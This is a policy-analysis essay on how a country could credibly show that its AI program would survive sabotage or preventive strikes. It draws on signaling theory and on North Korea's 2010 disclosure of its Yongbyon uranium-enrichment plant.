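# What Resilience a National AI Program Could Credibly Reveal

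## What sabotage would have to achieve, and what resilience means

A national AI program consists of the firms, laboratories, data centers and suppliers with which a country builds its most capable AI systems. Some scholars of international security now regard these programs as possible targets. A state that expects another country's program to give that country a decisive military or economic lead has a motive to disrupt it early, by hacking, covert sabotage or, at the extreme, missile strikes. The government behind the program could try to dissuade that state by arguing that an attack would be futile, because the program would lose some buildings and machines, carry on with what remained, and reach the same point not much later. The potential attacker has no reason to believe this without evidence, and some of that evidence would also help it attack.

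In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the American policy research organization RAND by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller calls such an action a preventive attack. The attacker uses armed force, or related means such as cyberattack, to weaken an adversary before a possible conflict or to remove a threat altogether. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), states have gone to preventive war when they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage in power.

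### The proposal that started the debate

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's project to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important domain. Because its rival would make the same threat, each would hold back from a bid for dominance. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how such sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and the poisoning of models to the destruction of data centers or chip supply chains. It adds that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see the other's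 program and sabotage it. A very resilient program would weaken the rival's ability to sabotage it, which is one reason strategists disagree about whether hardening a program is provocative.

The nuclear analogy is loose, as the proposal's own defenders say. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes MAIM as relying on preemption, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation. Under MAIM, a state would disrupt a threatening AI project without waiting to be attacked. The goal is to hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can move to a deterrence arrangement that they can verify better. On this account, sabotage has to delay superintelligence long enough for states to make that move.

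*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an earlier critique by Wildeford and Delaney, argues that sabotage may not achieve enough. A developer can rebuild a destroyed data center or move training to another one, and a state that doubts its attack would succeed may never launch it. Strategists call this second effect deterrence by denial, in which the defender discourages an attack by making success unlikely, without having to threaten revenge. The idea of attacking data centers is older than MAIM. In 2023 the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called for states to be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that this idea assumes stopping a project really does forestall the development of smarter-than-human systems.

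Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* later put probabilities on this chain of reasoning: about 70% that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence, about 60% that China would then attack or sabotage American AI development, and about 60% that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives roughly a 25% chance that the MAIM dynamic slows AI development by at least six months. The figures are one researcher's judgment. Resilience affects the last step, which Delaney doubts partly because the United States might keep going in hardened underground data centers or by training across many sites.

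Other strategists would make resilience the center of policy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States deter AI-fueled conflict partly by making its AI ecosystem more resilient. It presents this as a way to avoid disaster on the way to advanced AI, whoever is ahead. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* offers a mixture of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

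### What a frontier program needs

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers. Specialized chips run many examples through the model, measure how far each output is from the desired one, and shift each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The final numbers are called the model weights. The weights and the code to run them make up the trained model, and anyone who holds the file can copy it. Inference is the use of the finished model, when the chips compute an answer to a question with the weights held fixed.

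A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, so developers periodically save checkpoints from which training can resume. If a developer saves one every six hours and keeps a copy at another site, the sudden loss of a site destroys at most six hours of computation. The run can then continue if the developer has enough chips elsewhere.

An attack on training capacity slows progress by delaying the next model. Once AI systems do much of the research themselves, an attack on inference capacity would slow progress too, because those systems need inference to run. Hendrycks and Schmidt's proposal singles out the "intelligence recursion", in which AI carries out AI research with full autonomy. Such a recursion would use inference on a huge scale.

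A program at the frontier needs at least the following:

- Chips. Hendrycks and Khoja put the hardware for frontier development at billions of dollars.
- Buildings and power, including cooling and the lines that bring in electricity.
- Weights and checkpoints.
- Code and data: the training software, the text and other material the model learns from, and the records of which experiments worked.
- Staff who know how to run all this.
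- A supply of new chips, which depends on a small number of foundries and toolmakers. Hendrycks and Khoja think that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

Mueller's list of possible targets for a preventive attack is much the same but adds investors, whom a rival could try to frighten away. A program can duplicate some of these targets far more easily than others. A developer can copy weights, checkpoints, code and data in full and store them in another country. It can also buy spare chips and buildings, at great expense. It cannot copy experienced engineers, but it can avoid gathering them all in one place.

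### Delay, and when an attack pays

Delay is how much later a program reaches a given capability because of an attack. If a developer would have finished a model in March but, after an attack, finishes an equally capable one in November, the delay is eight months, regardless of how long the damaged building is out of service.

A long data center outage can cause an AI developer little delay. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. In September, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that the sites were still offline, and according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, Amazon's cloud business gave no timeline for recovery. A developer that trained its models on another continent would have lost almost no time to this half-year outage.

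Nobody planning an attack knows the delay in advance, so what enters the decision is the expected delay: each possible delay multiplied by its probability, then added up. An attack with one chance in three of costing the program 24 months, and otherwise no effect, has an expected delay of eight months. The rival attacks when

v × D > C

where D is the expected delay in months, v is what one month of delay is worth to the rival, and C is what the attack costs it. Both v and C are in the same arbitrary units, since only their ratio matters. The cost includes retaliation and the risk of a wider war as well as the price of the operation. An attack is futile when the delay it can expect to cause is worth less than it costs.

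| Value of one month (v) | Expected delay (D) | Worth of the delay (v × D) | Cost of attack (C) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 24 | 12 | Attack pays |
| 1 | 8 months | 8 | 12 | Attack is futile |
| 3 | 8 months | 24 | 12 | Attack pays |

The program in the last row is as resilient as the one above it, but the race is now close enough that eight months might decide who arrives first, and the rival values each month of delay three times as highly. Dividing cost by value gives the longest delay a rival can expect without having reason to attack, which is twelve months when a month is worth 1 unit and four when it is worth 3. A government could therefore disclose its program's resilience fully and truthfully, be believed, and still be attacked.

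Surviving an attack is therefore a much weaker achievement than making it futile. A program that loses a third of its chips but keeps every file and researcher and finishes eight months late has survived. Delaney counts an attack as sabotage if it delays development by at least six months. If an attack costs 12 units, the attacker gains from a six-month delay when each month of delay is worth more than 2 units.

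How much a month matters depends mostly on the gap between the rivals. Delaney stresses that there is no finish line at which a week's lead brings supremacy, and that China would be unlikely to lose its standing if its AI stayed nearly as good as America's. A recursion changes this, because a small lead in time could quickly grow into a large lead in capability. Fear also makes time more valuable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses "trampling" for the possibility that the United States would use a strategic advantage from AI to undermine another country's survival, and a government that takes this possibility seriously will go to great lengths to gain time. Mueller notes that a state that already had advanced AI might also attack, to preserve its lead.

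The rule simplifies by treating every month of delay as equally valuable. A rival that trails by six months would catch up after a six-month delay but not after a two-month one, so the sixth month may matter more than the first. The qualitative lesson still holds, but governments should not expect to use the rule to calculate their safety to the month.

A defender can act on each term of the rule, and the terms correspond to the three approaches in Mueller's chapter. Protecting the program lowers the expected delay. Threatening to respond raises the cost of sabotage. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, argues that American strategy has a significant gap here and proposes filling it with credible commitments to measures such as economic sanctions. Reassuring the rival lowers the value it places on delay. Unlike threats, resilience does not depend on knowing who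 attacked or being willing to retaliate. But the defender has to spend most of the money and accept most of the lost efficiency beforehand, whether or not an attack ever comes.

Resilience is also poor at deterring cheap attacks. Mueller observes that denial depends on attacking not being cheap, since otherwise there is little reason to hold back even when the odds of success are tiny. If each month of delay is worth 1 unit to the attacker, an attack that costs half a unit and might cause a 24-month delay is worthwhile if its chance of success is better than one in 48. A claim of futility therefore applies only to particular attacks at particular costs, and a government could honestly make it about missile strikes even if it were false of hacking. Closing off the cheap options also carries a risk. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that a rival that could no longer use covert means would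 have only missiles left to threaten with.

The rival acts on its own estimate of the expected delay, and Mueller insists that leaders' beliefs drive these decisions more than the facts do. Suppose the true delay is eight months, the rival believes it is 24, and each month is worth 1 unit to the rival. The rival gives up 12 units to gain 8, the program loses eight months, and both would have been better off had the rival known the truth. A credible showing of resilience does some good in this case. It is unnecessary if the rival already believes the delay is eight months, and if each month is worth 3 units, the rival will attack even if it knows the truth.

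Finally, some attackers do not care about delaying the program. The Gulf strikes were part of what *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report published by Egypt Independent, describes as an Iranian strategy of answering military might with economic pain. Mueller likewise expects that in a war over Taiwan, either power might hit the other's AI sector to coerce it or weaken its economy. Such an attacker gains from the damage itself, so proof that the program would still finish on time is irrelevant to it.

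### Slowing a program and destroying it

To destroy a program, an attacker would have to ensure that it never reached the capability in question, or reached it too late to matter. That would mean eliminating its chips, files, people and suppliers together. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts that destroying a rival's program is feasible, and notes that the two leading countries, China and the United States, both have nuclear weapons. Slowing a program is much easier. Because a delay can be enough to justify an attack, a government won't necessarily deter a rival by proving that its program can't be destroyed.

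Resilience is a program's ability to keep going, or recover soon, after losing sites, equipment, data or staff. Defensive measures such as air defense, concealment or thicker walls make a loss less likely, while resilience shortens the delay a loss causes. Either can reduce the expected delay. If an attack has an even chance of causing a 16-month delay, the expected delay is eight months, and the defender can cut that to four by halving either the chance or the length of the delay.

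A government can make four claims of this kind. It can say that its data centers are so dispersed that losing one would leave most of its computing capacity in place. It can say that it keeps spare copies of its weights and checkpoints safely elsewhere. It can claim to be capable of distributed training, in which one developer trains a single model on chips at several distant sites, so that no site is indispensable to a run. And it can claim fast reconstitution, meaning that it can quickly restore lost capacity to train and run models. Each can be measured by how many months it takes off the delay that sabotage causes.

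A program restarts only when it has everything it needs, so the slowest recovery sets the delay. If a developer can restore its files in a day, its power in five months and its chips in twelve after an attack, and the work goes on in parallel, the delay is about twelve months. Ten more copies of the weights would not shorten it. Getting the chips in six months would cut the delay to six, and the power supply would then be nearly as urgent as the chips. Mueller says something similar about protection in general: a scheme that leaves some weak points open may be worth little, because the adversary can choose to attack those.

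## What makes a claim of resilience believable

A rival considering an attack acts on its own estimate of how long the attack would delay the program, so a government that hopes to deter it through resilience has to change that estimate. Saying "we would recover quickly" may not change it, since a government with a fragile program would say the same. Since the 1970s, economists and political scientists have studied when one side can believe what another says about itself. Most of their answers depend on how easily a weak party could produce the same evidence as a strong one.

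### How evidence changes an estimate

Suppose a rival believes that an attack would delay a resilient program by eight months and a fragile one by 24. It cannot tell which type it faces, but it puts the chance of resilience at 40%. Its expected delay is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 24, or 17.6 months. If the rival values each month of delay at 1 unit and loses 12 units by attacking, it gains overall from the attack. It would hold back only if it put the chance of resilience above 75%, because the expected delay would then be less than 12 months.

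A government's announcement that its AI program is resilient should not change a rival's estimate, because a government with a fragile program would announce the same thing. If 40 of 100 programs that look alike from outside are resilient, and all 100 governments would make the announcement, the rival's estimate of the chance that any one of them is resilient stays at 40%.

A test can give better evidence. Suppose observers watch while the developer switches off its main site and tries to resume a training run elsewhere within a week. A resilient program passes 90% of the time, and a fragile one passes 15% of the time, by luck or by preparing specifically for the test. Of the 100 programs, 36 resilient ones and 9 fragile ones pass, so a program that passes has an 80% chance of being resilient. The expected delay from an attack on it falls to 11.2 months, and the attack is no longer worthwhile.

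In general, if p is the rival's estimate beforehand, a the chance that a resilient program passes and b the chance that a fragile one does, the estimate after a pass is

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

How much a pass raises the estimate depends on the ratio of a to b. Here the ratio is 6, and raising the estimate from 40% to 75% takes a ratio of 4.5. If fragile programs passed 30% of the time, a pass would raise the estimate only to 67%, the expected delay would be 13.3 months, and the rival would still attack. Making a test easier for resilient programs to pass therefore helps little if it also becomes easier for fragile ones.

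Testing can also make a resilient program look fragile. Of the 100 programs, 4 resilient ones and 51 fragile ones fail, so a rival who sees a program fail would put its chance of being resilient at only 7%. A government that is unsure of its own program has good reason to refuse a test.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

The boast in this example is cheap talk, a statement that requires no sacrifice and that a weak program would make as readily as a strong one. Cheap talk can be believable when both sides want the same outcome, as when a ship's captain radios that she will pass on the right and neither captain wants a collision. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) proved that such messages can carry less information the further apart the two sides' interests are, and none beyond a certain point. Interests conflict severely over resilience, because every program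 under threat wants its rival to think an attack would be futile, and fragile programs want this most.

A boast can still be slightly informative if lying is risky. If one fragile program in five would keep quiet to avoid embarrassment, the announcement in the example would raise the rival's estimate from 40% to 45%, still far short of 75%.

A costly signal is an act that a weak program could not or would not imitate. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) gives the standard example. Employers cannot see ability directly, but if able people find it easier to get a degree, a degree can identify them even if it teaches nothing useful. The signal works because less able people would have to put more time, effort and money into a degree than the higher wage is worth to them.

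Resilience is harder to signal than ability is in Spence's job-market model, because both kinds of worker there gain the same wage by seeming able, whereas a fragile program gains more than a resilient one by seeming resilient. Suppose a rival will attack unless it is convinced the program is resilient, and an attack would set a resilient program back 8 months and a fragile one 24. A signal can separate the two only if a resilient program would lose the equivalent of less than 8 months by sending it and a fragile one would lose the equivalent of more than 24.

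Spending a lot of money is therefore not enough to make a claim of resilience believable. If spending 10 units on something useless counted as proof, a resilient program would decline to spend 10 to save 8, while a fragile one would spend 10 to save 24. The spending has to be on something that resilience makes cheap. A developer with several complete sites can switch off its main site for a month and lose perhaps 2 units of efficiency. A developer with one complete site would first have to build the others, at a cost of perhaps 30, and would then no longer be fragile.

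James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make signals costly. They can sink costs by spending up front, as when they mobilize troops, or tie their hands by committing themselves so publicly that backing down would hurt them at home. Tying hands suits a promise to retaliate, which is about what the leader will choose to do. It suits a claim of resilience poorly, because that claim is about what is already true. A leader who stakes their reputation on a false claim is hurt only if an attack exposes it, and the claim is meant to prevent the attack. Spare sites and equipment, by contrast, are sunk costs.

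### Indices

Robert Jervis (1970), in *The Logic of Images in International Relations*, drew a different line, between signals and indices. Signals in Jervis's sense are statements or acts whose meaning rests on a shared understanding, such as a diplomatic note. A deceiver can send them as easily as an honest government can. Indices are statements or acts that observers take as evidence in themselves, because they believe them to be bound up with what the actor can do or intends to do. (Economists use "signal" more broadly, so a costly signal in Spence's sense may be an index in Jervis's.)

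For an AI program, an official speech about spare capacity is a signal, while the heat that a second data center gives off is an index. Indices appeal to a rival because it can gather them without the other side's help. But an index is only as reliable as the link the observer assumes between it and spare capacity, and a government that knows what its rival is watching can try to fake it. An empty hall is fairly cheap to build, though making it draw as much electricity as a full one for months costs more. Even then, the rival can't tell from the electricity use what the machines inside are computing.

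### Proof, and what silence means

Verifiable disclosure is evidence that the receiver can check without trusting the sender. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyze sellers who know how good their product is and can prove it. Both papers find that when proof is easy to provide, buyers should treat silence as a bad sign, and nearly every seller discloses.

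Suppose an attack would delay some programs by 4 months and others by 8, 16 or 24, that the four kinds are equally common, and that each program can prove its figure without any downside. If all stayed silent, the rival would expect the average delay, 13 months. The programs with delays of 4 and 8 months would look more resilient if they disclosed, so they do. The rival then expects a silent program to have a delay of 20 months, the average of 16 and 24. The 16-month program now gains by disclosing too, so the rival concludes that any program still silent has a delay of 24 months. A rival that attacks whenever it expects a delay of more than 12 months would attack silent programs even at the first step, when it expects 13.

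The result weakens if the rival isn't sure that the program could prove anything. Suppose half the programs of each kind have no means of proof, however resilient they are. The silent group then includes some good programs, and the rival expects a delay of about 15 months from a silent one. The 16-month program that could prove its figure prefers to say nothing. Silence about resilience is therefore weak evidence until governments have an accepted way to prove it. It is also weak evidence when proof has serious drawbacks, as it can when it helps an attacker choose its targets.

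### Claims of existence and claims of absence

A government that shows a rival three sites capable of training a frontier model can prove that it has at least three, but not that it has no others, because the rival can always suspect that one was left closed. Proof of an upper limit has to come from something else, such as a thorough search of the country or knowledge of how many chips the government could have obtained.

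Claims of resilience are mostly claims that enough spare capacity exists. This helps the defending government, which can convince a rival without accounting for everything it owns. But it has to show the sites at the same time. Otherwise, a developer with one set of chips and enough trucks could present the same machines at three sites on three different days.

But a claim that something exists can also depend on something else being absent. "Our second site would carry on if you destroyed the first" is true only if the second site doesn't depend on anything at the first. A shared password server, a dataset with no copy or reliance on the same few engineers could each make it false. A program can't directly show that it has no such dependencies, but it can come close by running the second site for a month with the first cut off, because most hidden dependencies would stop the work.

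Showing a rival some sites also leaves it guessing about those it has not seen. A rival that thought one, two, three and four sites equally likely would expect 2.5 on average. After seeing two at once and learning nothing else, it would rule out one and expect three. It would be surer that destroying one site would not stop the program, but it would also think the program larger and expect one site it had not seen, which may alarm it.

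### The announcement and the visit to Yongbyon

North Korea's uranium program is a useful test of these distinctions because the government first announced a capability and later let foreigners see it. To enrich uranium, engineers raise its share of the isotope uranium-235 by feeding uranium gas through fast-spinning tubes called centrifuges, which they link in groups called cascades. Power reactors use uranium enriched to about 3.5%, and bombs use uranium enriched to about 90%. Engineers can reconfigure a reactor-fuel plant to make bomb fuel.

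North Korean officials had long denied enriching uranium. In April 2009, after the UN condemned a rocket launch, North Korea expelled foreign inspectors and an American technical team from Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex. It also declared that it would build a light-water reactor and make the fuel itself. *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant* (Crail, 2010) reports that the country first publicly admitted to an enrichment program that June. In September it told the UN Security Council that its experimental enrichment had succeeded and was entering its "completion phase".

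Few foreign experts took North Korea's announcement at face value. "No one believed us," one of the officials who made it later told the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker, "including you, Dr. Hecker." The experts accepted that North Korea was interested in enrichment, and many had suspected a program for years, but they doubted that it was very advanced. The announcement didn't settle how far it had got, because a government with a few test machines would have had the same reasons to make it as one with a working plant, and the officials making it had spent years denying the program.

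Hecker had directed Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the United States designed its first nuclear weapons, and had visited Yongbyon three times before. In early November 2010 Jack Pritchard, a former American envoy, learned of a new enrichment plant while visiting Yongbyon. According to Crail, Pritchard told North Korean officials that the world would doubt the plant was peaceful, and urged them to show it to international inspectors or at least to Hecker. On 12 November they showed it to Hecker and two Stanford colleagues, John W. Lewis and Robert Carlin.

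*A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010) described the visit ten days later. The hosts took the group to a second-floor control room with windows overlooking two long halls. Hecker saw more than a thousand centrifuges in neat lines, each about 20 centimeters across and 1.8 meters high, where he had expected a few small cascades. The control room had flat-panel monitors and would have fitted into a modern American plant, whereas the other control rooms at Yongbyon looked decades old. The hosts allowed no photographs and hurried the visitors along. The chief process engineer admitted that the staff had not wanted to show the plant but had been ordered to.

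The visitors had to take much of what they learned on trust.

| What the hosts told the visitors | What the visitors saw | What the visitors could not confirm |
|---|---|---|
| The plant has 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades | More than a thousand centrifuges in two halls | The exact number |
| It is running | Lit displays, two operators, tanks and pipes | Whether the centrifuges were enriching uranium |
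| It can do 8,000 units of enrichment work a year | The outer casings, through a window | The rotors inside, which largely determine the output |
| It makes only reactor fuel | Monitors, too briefly to read them | The level of enrichment |
| Construction began in April 2009 and ended days ago | A building that Hecker had seen in 2008, when it held no centrifuges | Where the machines had been before |

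The number of machines is the best supported of these claims. The hosts said each of the two halls was 50 meters long, which fits the visitors' impression of a building about 100 meters long. Each hall held three lines of paired centrifuges, so the two together had about 600 meters of single rows. Two thousand machines in those rows would stand about 30 centimeters apart from center to center, which is about right for closely packed tubes 20 centimeters wide. Later photographs also support the number. Lewis and Lair (2025), in *a new enrichment plant at yongbyon*, put 1,968 machines in this hall, though they count twelve cascades while the hosts said there were six.

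The output is much less certain because it depends on how fast the rotors spin, which depends on their material. When pressed, the engineer told the visitors that the rotors were an iron alloy, which suggested a strong steel. Carlin and Hecker returned to the question in *A Closer Look at North Korea’s Enrichment Capabilities and What It Means* (2024), published on the North Korea website 38 North. They wrote that every estimate of North Korea's enrichment capacity still relied on their assessment of those rotors. If the rotors were aluminum, the estimates would be four times too high, and the plant's supposed maximum of 40 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium a year would be about ten.

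Hecker wrote only that the hosts' emphatic claim that the plant was running was "not inconsistent with what we saw". A finished plant that had yet to start would have looked much the same through a window. Seeing the hall was strong evidence that the machines existed, since a country without an advanced program could hardly have filled it, but weak evidence that they worked. Similarly, a visitor to a rival's spare data center could easily see rows of chips but could not tell by looking whether they were ready to take over a training run.

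### Where the machines came from

The hosts' timetable suggested earlier work that they had not disclosed. In *What I Found in North Korea*, Hecker (2010) says it was not credible that they had started the plant in April 2009 and finished it in November 2010. The plant needed special materials that North Korea probably could not make, and getting cascades to run smoothly is difficult. Iran had taken about 20 years to reach a similar scale. Yet Hecker had been inside the same building in February 2008, when it was a disabled plant for making reactor fuel rods, and American technicians had access to it until April 2009, so the machines had certainly arrived after that. Hecker concluded that North Korea had most likely built them and got them working at another site over many years before moving them to Yongbyon.

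The rule from the earlier example shows why this inference is reasonable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a visitor had put the chance of an earlier plant elsewhere at 50%. A country with such a plant might have an 80% chance of equipping the Yongbyon hall in 19 months, and a country without one a 10% chance. Seeing the hall finished in that time would raise the visitor's estimate of an earlier plant to 89%.

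If North Korea moved all its machines to Yongbyon, the earlier plant could be empty. But Hecker (2010), in that December's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought it more likely that the engineers had duplicated cascades they had already tested, and that another undisclosed plant existed, possibly for making bomb fuel. There were other reasons to suspect a second plant. American analysts had found traces of highly enriched uranium on aluminum tubes and documents that North Korea handed over in 2008. It would also have made little sense for North Korea to make bomb fuel in a previously inspected building and then show it to foreigners. Enrichment plants are small and hard to detect, and the one at Yongbyon had gone unnoticed under a bright blue roof in the middle of a site that satellites photographed regularly.

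Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar (no relation to John W. Lewis, who was on the visit), disagreed about the timetable. In Arms Control Wonk's *NORK Enrichment Facility* (2010), he guessed that North Korea had started installing centrifuges in June or September 2009. At one cascade a month, a rate he considered perfectly plausible, it would have had about 2,000 in place by the time of the visit. That schedule explains the installation but not how North Korea had made the centrifuges or learned to run them, which was the main reason for Hecker's doubts. Lewis's later work also favors an earlier plant, since he and Lair date a larger enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang, to 2003.

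Hecker thought that North Korea could not expand its program at will because it still had to import key materials and components. An outside constraint like this can put an upper limit on what a government might be hiding, which the visit itself could not do. North Korea wanted foreigners to believe that its program was peaceful. This was a claim of absence, since it meant that no plant anywhere in the country was making bomb fuel. Hecker noted that inspectors or instruments on site could easily have monitored what the Yongbyon plant produced, but they could not have ruled out another plant elsewhere.

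### Why North Korea showed the plant

The visit may have been meant to signal that bombing Yongbyon would no longer end the program, which would make it an early attempt to show that an attack would be futile. This is an inference from thin evidence. The hosts never mentioned a second plant, and if they meant the visitors to infer one, they did so by giving them a timetable that no expert would believe.

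In *Return trip to North Korea*, a briefing in Washington, Hecker (2010) said "We really don't know" why North Korea had shown the plant. He offered some guesses, none of which was about deterring a strike. North Korea might be serious about the reactor, which outsiders would soon see under construction anyway. It might want to head off speculation, or to admit to enrichment with a cover story. Or it might want to tell other countries not to underestimate it.

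A month later Hecker said more definitely that North Korea wanted the world to know it had modern centrifuges, and that the visitors were "credible messengers". The government might also have been hinting that it had a second route to a bomb, besides plutonium. The episode looked to him like part of a plan to improve North Korea's diplomatic position. Lewis thought the choice of building was a message to the United States about who was to blame for the centrifuges, because the building had been empty until the disarmament talks collapsed. Pritchard's advice suggests a simpler explanation, that officials wanted someone foreigners trusted to support their claim of a civilian purpose.

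These motives could coexist, and the visit's value as evidence doesn't depend much on which was strongest. More than a thousand centrifuges were there, whatever the hosts' reason for showing them. The motive matters more for what the hosts said but didn't show, such as the output figure, because a government that wanted to look strong would have had reason to exaggerate it.

### Later showings

North Korea has since shown more enrichment halls, but in photographs of its leader, Kim Jong Un, touring them. In September 2024 state media published five pictures, the first public images of the country's centrifuges, according to 38 North's *First Look at North Korea’s Uranium Enrichment Capabilities* (2024). The machines looked more advanced than those of 2010. Carlin and Hecker confirmed in 38 North that this was a different hall, almost certainly outside Yongbyon. NK Pro's *North Korea appears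 to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024) placed it at Kangson, although other analysts disputed the location at the time. Either way, the 2010 inference that North Korea had enrichment plants outside Yongbyon now had strong support. Whether the machines at Yongbyon had come from Kangson remained unknown.

State media published pictures of another visit in January 2025, which Lewis and Lair place at Yongbyon. In June 2026, state media showed Kim in a newly opened plant without saying where it was. Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* (2026) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has had no inspectors in the country since 2009, located the plant by comparing the photographs with satellite images, taken during construction, of a two-story building at Yongbyon. The agency concluded that the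 building could hold up to 28 cascades of the kind in the pictures. A year earlier, Lewis and Lair had suggested 24, 28 or 32 from the building's dimensions alone.

The photographs and satellite images are more informative together. A government can stage a photograph, and satellite images show only a roof, but it is harder to fake an interior that matches a building outsiders watched going up. The IAEA still could not confirm the number of centrifuges in each cascade, their performance or how much of the time they ran, according to Financial News' *North Korea Appears to Have Secured the Largest Nuclear Enrichment Facility* (2026). Hecker's group, which stood above the machines, had run into much the same limits.

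During the June visit, Kim claimed that North Korea had more than doubled its capacity to make weapons-grade material in five years. Associated Press reporters wrote in *North Korea unveils another nuclear plant* (ABC News, 2026) that there was virtually no way to verify this independently, but a rough check is possible. By Lewis and Lair's count, the halls finished by 2020 held 8,528 centrifuges. Adding the halls finished in 2022 and 2024, and 28 cascades in the new building, brings the total to 17,056, exactly double. This shows that Kim's figure is not far-fetched, but the evidence is limited because the count relies partly on North Korea's own pictures and doesn't measure how well the machines work.

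The stated purpose of these showings has also changed, from electricity in 2010 to bombs now. When Kim toured nuclear sites again on 25 November 2026, the reason given was the "reckless nuclear arms build-up" of enemy states, according to Xinhua's *Top DPRK leader inspects nuclear materials production sites* (2026). Zwirko (2026) reported in *Kim Jong Un inspects nuke facilities, says not seeking 'recognition' from anyone* that Kim also denied wanting other countries' "recognition". Carlin and Hecker wrote in 38 North that they thought Kim wanted the United States to believe North Korea had more than enough regional nuclear weapons, and therefore stay out of a war in Korea. This is closer to deterrence than anything the hosts said in 2010, but the aim is to deter American intervention, not a strike on the plants.

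Nobody outside North Korea knows how many enrichment plants it has. In September 2025 a South Korean minister said there were four. 38 North's *North Korea’s Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) allows that the country may have others that nobody has publicly identified, and construction continues at the known ones. By late October 2026 workers had finished the exterior of another extension at Yongbyon, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026).

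## How to show resilience without making attack easier

At Yongbyon, North Korean officials limited what Hecker's group could see and record. Any government that shows a rival part of a sensitive program has to decide how much to hold back, and this is especially hard when the aim is to prove resilience. To judge whether a program could survive an attack, a rival needs to know how many sites the program has, what each one does and which depend on one another. It would need much the same information to plan the attack.

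### When states reveal a secret capability

Armed forces have a similar problem with techniques that work only while the enemy does not understand them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) calls these clandestine capabilities. A tank still works after the enemy learns about it, but a method of disabling missiles electronically may fail as soon as the enemy repairs the weakness it exploits. A state can't deter anyone with a method it keeps secret, but it may lose the method by demonstrating it. Simply telling the enemy about it isn't credible, because a state without the method could make the same claim. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. After a spy ring revealed it, the Soviet Union took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover even some of the ability.

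*Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), a longer study by the same two scholars, argues that states nonetheless reveal secret capabilities fairly often during long peacetime rivalries. A state is more likely to do so if it could replace the capability and doubts that the rival could counter it. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States released radio intercepts to show that the Soviet government was lying about the incident. Other methods of interception existed, and the Soviet air defense forces were likely to resist changing their procedures. The United States allegedly concealed a program for interfering with Soviet military command, however, because the Soviet Union could have fixed the vulnerabilities it exploited fairly easily.

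The risk of revealing resilience depends on how easily a developer can change what it has revealed and how quickly a rival can exploit it. A developer that shows a rival where it stores one backup can easily move the backup the following week, but it can't move a data center. A rival can add an address to a target list in minutes, while acquiring enough missiles to hit twice as many sites may take years. A government therefore risks much less by revealing how many sites it has than by revealing where they are.

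In *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (2020), a response to Green and Long, David Allison and Stephen Herzog draw attention to the danger that a technology will spread once a state reveals it. This danger is greater for some claims of resilience than for others. A rival gains little from learning that a developer keeps many copies of its files. But if the developer explained its methods to prove that it could train one model across distant sites, the rival could adopt those methods and make its own program harder to sabotage.

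A state can also reveal what a capability does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s, Green and Long write, the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn that its stealth aircraft were effective while feeding it false information about the technology. Holmes (2020), reviewing their study in *Article Review 145*, writes more generally that a navy can show it can hit ships at a given range and still keep the missile's technical data secret. Similarly, in a switch-off test like the one described earlier, a developer could let witnesses watch the training run resume without telling them where. This would show that the program can survive losing the site that was switched off, but not whether the rival could also destroy the site where the run resumed.

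### Why reassurance exposes

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) analyzes the same tension in arms control. In its model, one state is tempted to arm in secret, and another can respond by attacking it or by building up its own forces. Both would be better off with an agreement, but monitoring has to be thorough enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather attack than keep the agreement. The obstacle is what inspectors learn beyond whether the other side is cheating. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspectors learned only that, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the two sides could always agree on closer inspection.

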